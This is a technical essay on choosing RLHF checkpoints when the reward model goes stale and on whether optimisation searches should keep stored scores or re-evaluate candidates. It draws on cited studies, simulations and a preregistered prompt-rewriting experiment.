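In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to choose checkpoints with less computation in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards for its own outputs. Their rule averages the rewards on the questions from recent training steps whose answers the model was least certain about. The training logs already contain this information, so the rule needs no extra evaluation.

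They describe the rule as consistently better than the usual alternatives, but their results for models trained on GSM8K are much less clear. They compared five rules, including the final checkpoint and the highest validation reward, using three models of at most about a billion parameters and four mathematics benchmarks. Each rule came first or tied for first in at least one of the 12 combinations, and many differences were smaller than the variation between training seeds. The rule also relies on the training reward. If an outdated reward model produces that reward, averaging it over the hardest questions doesn't make it independent of that model.

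A developer with too few items for a separate validation set can split them repeatedly. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) randomly split its bank of 100 evaluation prompts 200 times, each time picking the best checkpoint on one part and measuring it on the other. In six of seven settings, the most frequent choice matched the checkpoint used for the main results, and the held-out scores matched the reported ones. Selection didn't inflate the results there, which is a reason to measure the bias before assuming it is large.

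### Reweighting the old preferences

Choosing an earlier checkpoint limits the damage from an outdated reward model, but updating the reward model may allow training to continue usefully. The obvious update is to collect new preferences on the current model's replies. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper one that reuses the old preferences and gives more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write. For replies A and B to the same prompt, the weight is

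[p_now(A) / p_start(A)] × [p_now(B) / p_start(B)],

where p_now is the probability that the current model writes the reply and p_start the probability that the starting model does. If training has made A three times as likely and B half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The old label is still valid because a person's preference between two replies doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

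In the example with reply lengths, this would give more weight to the starting model's rare 200-word replies and flatten the line. It would work only if there were enough such replies. A pair with a weight of 1,000 counts as much as 1,000 ordinary pairs, so one odd label could distort the whole reward model. Accordingly, the paper's upper bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

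Ideally the reward model would be retrained after every update to the policy, but that would take too much computation, so the method alternates between retraining the reward model and training the policy on 100,000 sampled replies. Shorter intervals gave worse final results, perhaps because each retraining also resets a network that predicts rewards during training, and that network takes time to become accurate again.

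The table gives win rates against reference replies. A large reward model judged the replies and also supplied the original preferences. Standard training means PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method, except for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which used a related method called GRPO.

| Task and model | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
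| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chat. The first row averages three training runs, and the other rows come from one run each. For Pythia 1B, three stages took 19% longer than standard training. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

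It is much less clear that the weights caused these gains. Ackermann and colleagues capped the probability ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001 to keep extreme weights from dominating. The maximum weight was therefore about 1.002, and a pair that had become a trillion times less likely would have a weight of about 0.97. Stronger weighting, with powers up to 0.03 and no cap, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend.

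The method also penalises the policy for moving away from the model at the end of the previous stage, rather than from the starting model as in standard training. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model. None of the comparisons retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the rest could come from retraining itself rather than from the weights. The theoretical argument for correcting the shift is sound, but these experiments are better evidence for training in stages than for the weights.

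### Collecting new preferences each round

In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers repeatedly collect preferences on the latest model's replies, train a new reward model, and train the policy against it. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), Bai and colleagues first used this approach in 2022 because their reward models had seen too few high-scoring replies to judge them well. They restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model in each round.

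Wolf and colleagues tested how best to carry information from one round to the next. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a set made for simulated preference experiments. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied preferences in place of people, and a smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, learned from them. Most settings had eight training runs.

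The handling of old preference data mattered a great deal. Keeping all of it worked better than using only the newest data or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. In the first round, policies that moved very far from the starting model ended up with negative true scores, but by the fourth round this no longer happened with any of the three options.

Keeping all the data also means having more of it, up to four times as much by the last round, so the better result from doing so isn't evidence that old preferences are as useful as new ones. The mixed sample is a fairer comparison because it was the same size as the newest data alone, and it did slightly better. At least in this setting, the amount of preference data seems to matter more than its age, as long as some of it is recent.

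Combining reward models from different rounds was less useful. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as the newest one alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the minimum did almost as well as keeping all the data.

The most relevant choice for checkpoint selection is which policy to start each round from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst, because a policy that had overoptimised in an early round didn't recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the latest policy's weights with those of its previous starting point gave steady improvement on average, but didn't rescue the worst runs. A developer therefore has more reason to avoid an overoptimised checkpoint if they plan to continue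 training from it than if they plan only to deploy it.

Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Within every round, the new reward model's scores diverged from the true scores again once the policy had moved far enough, so even a fresh reward model goes out of date as the policy trains against it.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used the same cautious combination for one of the comparison methods in a larger project, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. In each round, they collected 400 batches of 64 simulated preferences, retrained the reward model on all the data so far, and restarted the policy from its original weights. They note that shorter rounds improve results but require retraining from scratch more often, which takes a lot of compute.

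Their main method instead updates both models slightly after every batch. It needed fewer than 20,000 preferences to match a policy whose reward model had learned from 200,000 preferences on the starting model's replies. Fresh data explains only part of this gain, since the method also chooses informative pairs to label. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse was one remedy, but preventing the collapse with a small change to the training signal gave better results.

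Frequent updates also create a feedback loop in which the policy learns from the reward model's scores and the reward model learns from the policy's replies. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this loop with game theory. If the policy stops writing some kind of reply, the next reward model gets no new evidence about that kind of reply.

Some newer methods update the reward model without fully retraining it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates only a small component in each round. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model on the policy's latest replies, after filtering out the ambiguous ones. These methods may keep the reward model current, but two checkpoints' logged scores may then come from different versions of it.

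### Pooling samples from several rounds

The same difficulty arises when a developer wants to reuse the best replies from several rounds of training. Ackermann and colleagues mention that Llama 3's training included several rounds of rejection sampling, which keeps a model's best-scoring replies as new training data. If each round has its own reward model, the stored scores can't be compared across rounds, because each reward model can have its own zero point, as with ensembles.

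Suppose the first round's reward model scores every reply 2 points above its quality, and the third round's model scores every reply 1 point below. Each model ranks its own round's replies perfectly.

| Reply | Round | True quality | Stored score | Stored score minus round average | Score from third reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
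| C | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

Ranking by stored score puts the two first-round replies at the top, although they are the worst. Subtracting each round's average removes the difference in zero points, but it also removes the real improvement between rounds, so B ties with D. The order is right only when the same reward model scores all four replies. Wolf and colleagues standardise scores to compare reward models, which is safe because the models score the same replies.

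A reward model trained on preferences from all rounds is a safer choice for comparing checkpoints than one trained only on the latest replies, even if the latter is newer. The newer model may be as unreliable on old replies as the first reward model was on new ones. Ideally, the chosen model also hasn't been trained on the replies it has to score.

*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) illustrates that last condition. It describes a clothes-folding robotics system that placed first among 62 teams in the simulation stage of a competition. The system learned from attempts pooled over many rounds, and one network both controlled the robot and predicted whether an attempt would succeed. After the network had trained on an attempt, its predictions for that attempt became too extreme to be useful, so Larchenko stored each prediction when the attempt was made and never recomputed it.

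Instead, the system relied less on the stored predictions as they aged. Each batch's share of the training mix fell by 2% per training iteration, down to a floor of a tenth. The training signal also came to depend more on whether the attempt had succeeded, compared with the usual success rate for that garment. The simulator had checked success directly, so that result didn't depend on an outdated prediction. Developers with unit tests or answer keys can keep the results in the same way, as long as the tests haven't changed.

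Larchenko also returned four times to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and trained it on everything collected since, including attempts by newer checkpoints. This reportedly helped when progress had stalled, though the project ran no controlled comparison. An older checkpoint can therefore become useful again when trained on pooled data, even if a newer one scores higher.

### A procedure for choosing

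1. Save checkpoints throughout training and log which reward model produced each score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends versioning the prompts, thresholds and scaling rules along with the model, since they all affect the reward. If the reward model changed during training, rescore sample replies from every checkpoint with one version.
2. Make a shortlist. A low reward early in training is a good reason to drop a checkpoint, because the reward model is still reliable there. A high reward late in training is a weaker reason to keep one. Taking the five highest scores could leave five neighbouring checkpoints from after the true peak, so include some from the middle of the run, as well as the last one and the starting model.
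3. Score the shortlist with something that did not guide training, such as unit tests, human comparisons or a judge from another model family. A second reward model trained on the same preferences is a poor substitute because it may make the same mistakes. Use the same items, settings and scorer version for every checkpoint.
4. Compare checkpoints item by item, as in the example with five checkpoints, and calculate a margin of error for each difference. The number of items should depend on the smallest difference that would change the decision.
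5. Fix the choice before measuring the winner on new items, and report that result instead of the score that won.

For the five checkpoints, this procedure would drop step 200 early and rule out step 1,000 after the paired comparison, but it would not settle the choice between steps 400 and 600. A developer who trusts the independent scorer should take step 600, which is still more likely to be the better one. If the scorer could be missing some kinds of damage, step 400 is a reasonable alternative because it has had less training against the outdated reward model, and choosing it is expected to lower measured accuracy by at most about 2 points.

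## Deciding whether a search should keep stored scores or measure again

A search that compares each new candidate with an incumbent can either keep the incumbent's stored score or measure the incumbent again. Keeping the stored score requires fewer evaluations and, while the scorer stays the same, often leads to better search results, even though that score becomes a poor estimate of quality. When the scorer changes, the search has to re-score every old candidate that it still compares with new ones.

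### The two procedures

At each step, a search has an incumbent and a challenger, which is usually a modified copy of the incumbent.

- With stored scores, the search scores only the challenger, and accepts it if it beats the score that got the incumbent accepted. Each step takes one evaluation.
- With re-evaluation, the search scores both candidates anew, keeps the higher scorer and discards both scores. Each step takes two evaluations.

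Li gives an example of a search that stores scores and one that measures again. FunSearch, which evolves computer programs, keeps scores in a database. The prompt optimiser GEPA tests the existing prompt and its proposed replacement together on a fresh batch of tasks.

Suppose the incumbent's true quality is 70 and every score has a standard error of 3 points. The table gives a challenger's chance of being accepted.

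| Challenger's true quality | Stored score of 70 | Stored score of 76 | Both scored again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 84% | 16% | 76% |
| 68 | 25% | 0.4% | 32% |

An accurate stored score gives the best balance, because only the challenger's score contains noise. But stored scores don't stay accurate. If the incumbent's score is too low, say 64, even the challenger with a quality of 68 wins 91% of the time, and its score replaces the 64. If the incumbent's score is too high, few challengers can beat it, so it stays. The stored score can therefore only go up, and lucky scores raise it faster than real improvements do.

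A search can get stuck when the test is small. A prompt that solves 70% of tasks has a 24% chance of solving all four in a batch of four. If the search keeps that perfect score and replaces a prompt only when another scores strictly higher, nothing can ever replace it.

When challengers don't depend on the incumbent, a search with stored scores is equivalent to best-of-N, because the incumbent after N draws is the one with the highest score, and the winner's curse applies in full.

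Re-evaluation removes this ratchet, but the incumbent can then lose to a worse challenger at any step. An incumbent with a quality of 70 that is measured again each time survives ten challengers with a quality of 68 only 2% of the time, compared with 96% if it keeps a stored score of 76. An inflated score shuts out better challengers, but it also keeps worse ones from replacing a good incumbent.

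### Re-evaluating to remove lucky survivors

The usual argument for re-evaluation comes from evolutionary computation, which has used searches that keep the better of two candidates for decades. *Half a billion simulations* (Schmitt, Rey-Coyrehourcq and colleagues, 2015) searched for the values of five unknown parameters in SimpopLocal, a model of how early towns grew. Because the model is partly random, the search ran each set of values 100 times and scored it on three measures of fit.

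With millions of settings to score, some were bound to look better than they were. Schmitt and colleagues therefore used one evaluation in a hundred to rescore an earlier setting. They expected a setting that had scored well by luck to get a more accurate score the second time and drop out.

The search ended with 200 settings. When Schmitt and colleagues ran each of them another 10,000 times, only 62 remained on the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on all the measures. Re-evaluating 1% of the time evidently didn't remove the need for a careful final measurement. The other 138 weren't necessarily bad choices, since some may have been only slightly worse than a close neighbour. The study didn't include a run without re-evaluation, so we can't tell from it how much the 1% helped.

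### When re-evaluation makes a search less tolerant of noise

Mathematical results for simple searches are less favourable. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2013) studies a search for a string of n ones, where a string's true score is the number of ones in it. At each step, the search flips each bit with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if its measured score is at least as high. With probability p, a measurement instead scores a copy of the string with one random bit flipped.

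With stored scores, the expected number of steps is at most of order n² + n/(1 − p). Even when 99% of measurements are wrong (p = 0.99), the second term is only 100n. With re-evaluation, the search finishes in a reasonable time only if p is at most of order (log n)/n, which approaches zero as the string length n grows. Qian and colleagues took the re-evaluation result from earlier work by Droste.

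The difference arises near the end of the search, when few bits are still wrong. If k bits are wrong, a mutation fixes one with probability roughly k/n, which is then small. With probability close to p, noise makes the parent look one bit worse than it is, so a child that has lost a correct bit ties with the parent and replaces it. Unless p is tiny, the search loses correct bits faster than it gains them.

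Requiring the child to win by a margin prevents this. Qian and colleagues proved that with a margin of one bit, a search with re-evaluation can tolerate a p of at least 1/(2e), or about 18%. A margin of two bits makes it about as tolerant as a search with stored scores, and a smoothed version of the margin works for any p. So in this problem, re-evaluation alone wasn't worth the extra evaluations, and even with a fixed margin it was only about as tolerant as using stored scores.

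They also found that noise can help when the score leads away from the best solution. A search that always follows such a score gets stuck, and occasional mistakes help it escape. They suggest that noise matters mainly for problems that are otherwise fairly easy.

### How a good parent loses by bad luck

In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2025) proved an even sharper contrast for LeadingOnes, a problem where the score is the number of ones before the first zero. For example, 1110111 scores 3. One wrong bit near the start therefore removes most of the score.

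Take a string of 100 bits that starts with 80 ones. Each mutation flips one random bit, and 10% of measurements score a copy with one random bit flipped. With re-evaluation, a typical setback happens like this:

1. Only a flip of bit 81 can improve the string, and this has a probability of 1%.
2. In 80% of steps, the mutation damages the run of ones. If it flips bit 61, for example, the child has a true score of 60.
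3. In 8% of steps, noise hits one of the parent's first 80 bits. If it hits bit 31, the parent gets a score of 30.
4. The child wins by 60 to 30, and the search discards a parent that was worth 80.

A damaged child replaces the parent in about 3% of steps and loses 27 places on average. A real improvement happens in at most 1% of steps and gains about two places, so the search can't keep or extend a run of 80 ones.

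With stored scores, the parent keeps its score of 80. The damaged child can match it only if noise flips bit 61 back during the measurement, which happens in fewer than one step in a thousand.

In the proof, the search can be in one of three states: the stored score is right, too high or too low. The noise rate is q.

- The stored score becomes too high only if noise repairs one particular bit, which has a probability of at most q/n per step.
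- It becomes too low only if a mutation finds a real improvement and noise then spoils its measurement. This also has a probability of at most q/n. The child still has to match the old stored score to get in, so the threshold doesn't fall.
- From either wrong state, the search has a probability of at least (1 − q)/n per step of getting back to a correct score. If the score is too high, it gets there by flipping the one wrong bit, so that the new string deserves the score.

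Errors are therefore rare enough, and repairs common enough, that wrong scores lengthen the search by a factor of at most (1 + q)/(1 − q). Including the improvements that noise spoils, the expected total is at most about

(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)².

With 10% noise, the formula gives 1.36n², compared with n² without noise. With re-evaluation, the time grows faster than any power of n once the noise rate grows faster than (log n)/n².

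Antipov and Doerr also tested strings of 8 to 512 bits, with 128 runs per setting. The search performed about as well with stored scores as it did without noise, even at fairly high noise rates. When it re-evaluated solutions instead, it struggled on quite short strings unless the noise was very weak.

The argument holds only if mutations vary more than the noise does, so that finding a candidate whose true score is as high as the inflated one is easier than getting another inflated score. In this model, an inflated score is always the true score of a string one flip away. This is not guaranteed for scores from a small test set. A prompt that solves 70% of tasks may have a stored score of 100%, and the search may be unable to reach any prompt that solves them all.

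Neither keeping stored scores nor measuring again is always better. Antipov and Doerr cite earlier analyses of an ant-colony algorithm, a search modelled on how ants find paths, applied to routes with random travel times. The algorithm essentially can't solve the problem without re-evaluation, but copes well with noise when it re-evaluates.

### Noise as a temperature

According to Li, a search with re-evaluation sometimes accepts a worse challenger in the long run because it discards every score, and it does so more often when scores are noisier. Noise plays a role similar to temperature in physics, where a hotter system makes more moves in the wrong direction.

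If score noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale b, a challenger whose quality exceeds the incumbent's by Δ wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where β = 1/b.

Let π₀(x) be how often the search would visit candidate x if it accepted every proposal, and let f(x) be the true quality of x. With selection, the long-run frequency of x is proportional to

π₀(x) · e^(βf(x)).

Soft best-of-N uses the same exponential weighting, except that there the developer chooses β, and here the noise determines it.

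Average quality therefore reaches a plateau. If unselected proposals have normally distributed quality with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the plateau is at μ₀ + βσ₀². Further steps then only move the search between candidates of similar average quality. For normal noise with standard deviation σ and small changes at each step, β is approximately 1.13/σ. Averaging each score over four times as many tasks halves σ, which doubles the plateau's height above μ₀.

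The result requires reversible mutation, meaning that without selection, the search moves from any candidate A to any candidate B as often as it moves back. It isn't clear that a language model's rewrites satisfy this.

### A simulation at equal cost

Li compared both procedures with independent best-of-N, giving each the same number of evaluations. In the simulation, the quality of fresh candidates has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A child's quality is 90% of its parent's plus a random change. The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread of quality among fresh candidates divided by the spread of the noise. The table shows the true quality of the candidate each method returns, averaged over 2,000 runs.

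| Signal-to-noise ratio | Evaluations | Stored scores | Re-evaluation | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 512 | 2.03 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 8,192 | 3.52 | 1.14 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 32,768 | 4.26 | 1.13 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 32 | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 512 | 6.01 | 3.63 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 9.16 | 3.70 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 10.41 | 3.64 | 3.92 |

Stored scores beat re-evaluation in every row. Re-evaluation stops improving by 512 evaluations, so further evaluations add nothing. With noisy scores and a small budget, best-of-N beats both methods, so a developer limited to a few hundred noisy evaluations may do better to sample independently than to search.

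The incumbent's stored score overstates its quality by more as the search continues. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the excess was 1.98 after 32 evaluations, 2.89 after 512 and 3.62 after 8,192. At that last point, a candidate with a quality of 3.5 would have a stored score of about 7.1. At a ratio of 3, the excess was 0.47, 0.74 and 0.96 after the same numbers of evaluations.

More precise scores also helped much more than a longer search. Averaging nine independent scores for each candidate raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 3. With stored scores, a search using 512 of these averages (4,608 evaluations) reaches a quality of 6.01, compared with 3.52 for a search using 8,192 single evaluations. Averaging reduces random noise but not lasting scorer error.

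### A run with a language model

Stored scores no longer had an advantage when Li tried both procedures with a real language model. Claude Haiku 5.5 rewrote short Python programs for packing items into as few bins as possible. A program's score was a lower limit on the number of bins needed, divided by the number it used. Each comparison used 1, 4, 16 or 64 random packing problems from a pool of 200, and Li treated a program's average score over the whole pool as its true quality. Li ran six searches per setting.

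| Problems per score | Quality with re-evaluation | Quality with stored scores | Excess in the final stored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9505 | 0.9503 | 0.0151 |
| 4 | 0.9509 | 0.9508 | 0.0099 |
| 16 | 0.9535 | 0.9521 | 0.0033 |
| 64 | 0.9551 | 0.9544 | 0.0015 |

The quality columns compare the procedures after equal numbers of steps, which gives re-evaluation twice as many evaluations. With the same number of evaluations, keeping stored scores gave quality 0.0003 to 0.0012 lower than re-evaluation, and none of these differences was distinguishable from noise. When each score used one problem, the final stored score was too high, and the error was more than three times the quality gained by using 64 problems per score.

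Inflated scores had almost stopped the searches that stored them. In the second half of the run, these searches accepted 0 to 1.5 challengers on average, depending on the setting, while searches with re-evaluation accepted 5.5 to 13.

Li's likely explanation is that re-evaluation tests both programs on the same problems, so the difficulty of the batch cancels out. A stored score comes from a different batch, which made the comparison 1.87 times as noisy. When Li added this extra noise to the simulation, stored scores mostly did no better than re-evaluation until about 500 evaluations, and did better only after that. The language-model searches had at most 400 evaluations. Li did not run re-evaluation with separate batches, which would have tested the explanation directly.

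This was one exploratory setting, so it doesn't overturn the simulation. It does suggest that re-evaluation may help mostly because candidates are scored on the same problems, not because the scores are fresh. A search can also get that benefit by storing each candidate's results on one fixed set of problems, although reusing the same problems in every round has its own risks.

### Predictions that failed

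Li also used the temperature theory to predict the levels that searches with re-evaluation would reach, and registered the predictions before running the searches. The predicted levels were wrong. Searches did better with more problems per score in six of seven settings, but almost any theory would predict that.

On bin packing, searches achieved 62–88% of the predicted gain when the model edited the existing program, and 109–119% when it wrote new ones. The prediction error seemed to depend on how closely a child's quality followed its parent's. Li registered that relationship too, and its direction held in two new bin-packing settings. The numerical prediction met the registered criterion in both, but failed in one after Li corrected the error estimate for proposals that several searches shared.

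In a second domain, prompts for counting letters, even the direction was wrong. Searches using small edits reached 75.6% accuracy, while the theory predicted 47.4%, and those using bolder rewrites reached 78.1%, compared with a predicted 67.4%. These accuracies come from a single stored evaluation of each prompt, so some of the excess over the predictions may be luck.

Another registered test examined searches that start from a strong candidate. Li started searches with re-evaluation from a packing program whose quality, measured on all 200 problems, was 0.9559. If the searches were just slow to settle, they should have stayed near the predicted levels of 0.9531 to 0.9548, but after 300 steps they had fallen to between 0.9505 and 0.9519. A follow-up tested whether programs selected by a search lose more quality than equally good ones found without selection. The main test was inconclusive,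 and later measurements suggested that they do, but only by a narrow margin.

The formula is therefore not reliable enough to forecast where a real search will level off. The loss of quality matters more in practice, because the 0.9559 was not a lucky score and the searches did lose a better program. A developer who uses re-evaluation can guard against this loss by saving strong incumbents during the search and comparing them with the last one at the end.

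### Averaging repeated measurements of the incumbent

A search can combine old and new scores by measuring the incumbent again at each step and keeping a running average. In the example with a standard error of 3 points, the incumbent's average has a standard error of 1 point after nine new measurements. A challenger with a quality of 73 then wins 83% of the time and one with a quality of 68 wins 26% of the time, close to the figures for a perfectly accurate stored score. It is best to leave out the score that got the incumbent accepted, but including it does little harm by then. Adding a lucky 76 to nine scores averaging 70 raises the average by only 0.6.

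Averaging works well when the noise comes mostly from an inconsistent judge. It is less useful when the noise comes from the choice of test problems, because the challenger's own batch may still be unusually easy or hard. In Li's bin-packing data, the standard deviation was 0.0082 for a single score and 0.0062 for the difference between two programs' scores on the same problem. So even if the incumbent's true score were known exactly, comparing a challenger's single score with it would be noisier than testing both programs on the same problem.

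### When the scorer changes

All these results assume that the scorer stays the same. If it changes, a stored score contains an offset as well as noise, and searching longer doesn't reduce that offset.

Suppose the incumbent has a true quality of 70 and an accurate stored score of 70. If the judge then becomes 5 points stricter, a challenger with a quality of 73 scores 68 on average, so its chance of being accepted falls from 84% to 25% and the search stalls. If the judge becomes 5 points more lenient instead, a challenger with a quality of 68 is accepted 84% of the time, up from 25%, so the search can replace a good incumbent with a worse candidate.

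The LeadingOnes argument does not apply here because it relies on the search eventually finding a candidate that deserves the stored score, and under a stricter judge such a candidate may not exist. Re-evaluating at every step solves the problem because the current judge scores both candidates, so a uniform shift cancels out.

Storing scores while the judge is unchanged and re-scoring once when it changes usually takes fewer evaluations than re-scoring at every step. Over 1,000 steps, re-scoring the incumbent every time adds 1,000 evaluations, while re-scoring an archive of 200 candidates after each of two judge updates adds 400. If the search can still pick older members as parents, it should re-score the whole archive, not just the incumbent. Otherwise it will keep choosing candidates with inflated old scores long after the incumbent has been replaced. Any running averages also have to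 restart with scores from the new judge.

### Re-scoring candidates after refitting a proxy

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of re-scoring into a search for engineering programs, such as battery-charging schedules. A real test in such fields can take hours or days, so Janus uses fast proxy scorers to decide which candidates to test. A language model writes the proxies as short programs, and the system fits them to the real results collected so far.

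Liu and colleagues show in protein design that a fixed proxy can mislead a search. They trained a proxy on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein and used its scores to guide a search. As the search moved away from the training data, the proxy score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

Janus keeps the results of real tests, because the real test doesn't change, but it recomputes proxy scores. Whenever a batch of new real results arrives, it refits the proxies and re-scores the candidates still waiting for a real test. A proxy score only affects a candidate's place in that queue, and only a real result can make a candidate the new incumbent. An outdated proxy score can therefore waste a test or delay a good candidate, but it can't become the score to beat.

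On five design tasks, Janus needed 59.1% fewer real tests on average to reach 99% of the final improvement of a matched search without proxies. Each result averages three runs. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, and every removal made the results worse on both tasks they tried. They didn't remove re-scoring alone, so the experiments support the system as a whole but don't show how much re-scoring contributes.

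### Keeping scores comparable without re-scoring

Scores can also stop being comparable when candidates are tested on different items. Luo, Huang and colleagues studied this in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026), on searches for better agent scaffolds, the programs that coordinate an agent's model calls and tools. To save money, their method tests the first 10 scaffolds on all 300 items and each later one on only 60. It chooses those 60 because scaffolds tend to differ on them, so an average over them isn't on the same scale as an average over all 300.

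The method uses the first 10 scaffolds to fit a statistical model of how the items behave, then freezes that part of the model. For each later scaffold, it combines the 60 observed results with predictions for the other 240. Every score is then an estimate for the same 300 items, so the search never has to re-score its archive.

Luo and colleagues checked this on 24 completed searches that had tested every scaffold on all 300 items. They replayed each search with only part of the results available.

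| | Raw averages | Completed with the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with full scores | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Close pairs in the right order | 69.8% | 73.2% |
| Average shortfall of the chosen top ten | 1.02 points | 0.43 points |

The rank correlations were almost identical, but using raw averages to choose the top ten more than doubled the quality lost. A developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem. Comparing raw averages gives scaffolds with easier items an unearned advantage, which is the same kind of error as comparing old scores with new ones.

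Testing the scaffolds on the same items mattered here too. When each scaffold got its own 60 items from a pool of 120 informative ones, the method ordered only 67.4% of close pairs correctly.

In new searches, the frozen model made less difference. Without it, the average test score on four benchmarks fell by 1.2 points, but scores on two of them went up. Choosing items at random lowered the average by 2.9 points, and skipping the final round of extra testing lowered it by 1.7. With three runs per benchmark, the effect of the frozen model is uncertain.

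A frozen reference corrects for differences in items but not for a change in the scorer. If a new judge graded the later scaffolds, the model would still predict the missing results from the old judge's behaviour, and each score would mix the two standards. The developer would have to run the new judge on the first 10 scaffolds, refit the model, and re-score the rest of the archive. If the system has saved the scaffolds' outputs, the new judge can grade those, and the developer doesn't have to run the agents again.

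## Limiting the damage when one test set decides many rounds

Testing every candidate on the same items makes comparisons more precise, but a search that reuses those items every round gradually adapts to them, so its scores rise faster than its real quality. Using more items shrinks this gap considerably. Stricter rules for accepting changes avoid harm in single decisions, but in the preregistered study by Hu and Tang, none of them improved the final result of a whole search.

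### How valid scores become misleading

Suppose a search tests prompts on 16 items, and a new rewrite has the same true accuracy as the incumbent. The two get different results on four of the items, and each of those four is equally likely to favour either prompt. The search accepts the rewrite if it wins at least three of the four, which happens 31% of the time. An accepted rewrite scores, on average, 15 percentage points higher than the incumbent on these 16 items.

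Those 15 points would disappear on 16 new items, but they stay when the same 16 are reused. If the model always answers a given prompt the same way, even rescoring the new incumbent gives exactly the same result. The next rewrite is usually an edited copy of this incumbent. If it keeps the answers that happened to be right, it keeps the 15 points, and another lucky change can add to them. If it changes those answers, it has to make up the 15 points before it can win.

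A prompt's score on these items is right on average at first, because no one has used the items to choose it, but this stops being true for prompts descended from earlier winners. The formulas for the winner's curse describe a single choice among candidates that the items have not yet influenced, so they don't predict the bias that builds up over rounds.

### A preregistered study

Hu and Tang measured the build-up in their prompt-rewriting loops. Each loop ran for 20 rounds of four rewrites and used a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 selection items. They measured real accuracy on 600 held-out items that were not used to write or choose instructions.

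They fixed the design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool of 256 items, so the number of selection items affected only the scoring. In their earlier exploratory runs, a larger selection set had also given the model more varied failures to learn from.

The study covered three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving mathematics problems (GSM8K). Every loop started from a one-sentence instruction. The table shows averages over eight runs per setting, in percentage points. "Excess" is the final score on the selection items minus held-out accuracy.

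| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Excess, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The excess was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and fell to 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and fell just short of significance on Banking77.

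More items also led to better instructions on TREC, where the 256-item loop beat the 16-item loop in 15 of 16 paired runs. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so it could easily be chance. The larger set required 16 times as many evaluations, so the TREC result doesn't show that a large set is the best use of a fixed number of evaluations.

The excess grew as the loops ran. With 16 items, the incumbent's score was on average 7.6 points too high in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 items, the averages were 0.0, 0.7 and 1.7. All these figures are after subtracting the error already present in the starting instruction's score.

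Most of the rewrites were harmful, so the loops had many chances to accept a bad one. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence TREC instruction usually helped, but across all tasks only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they would have replaced.

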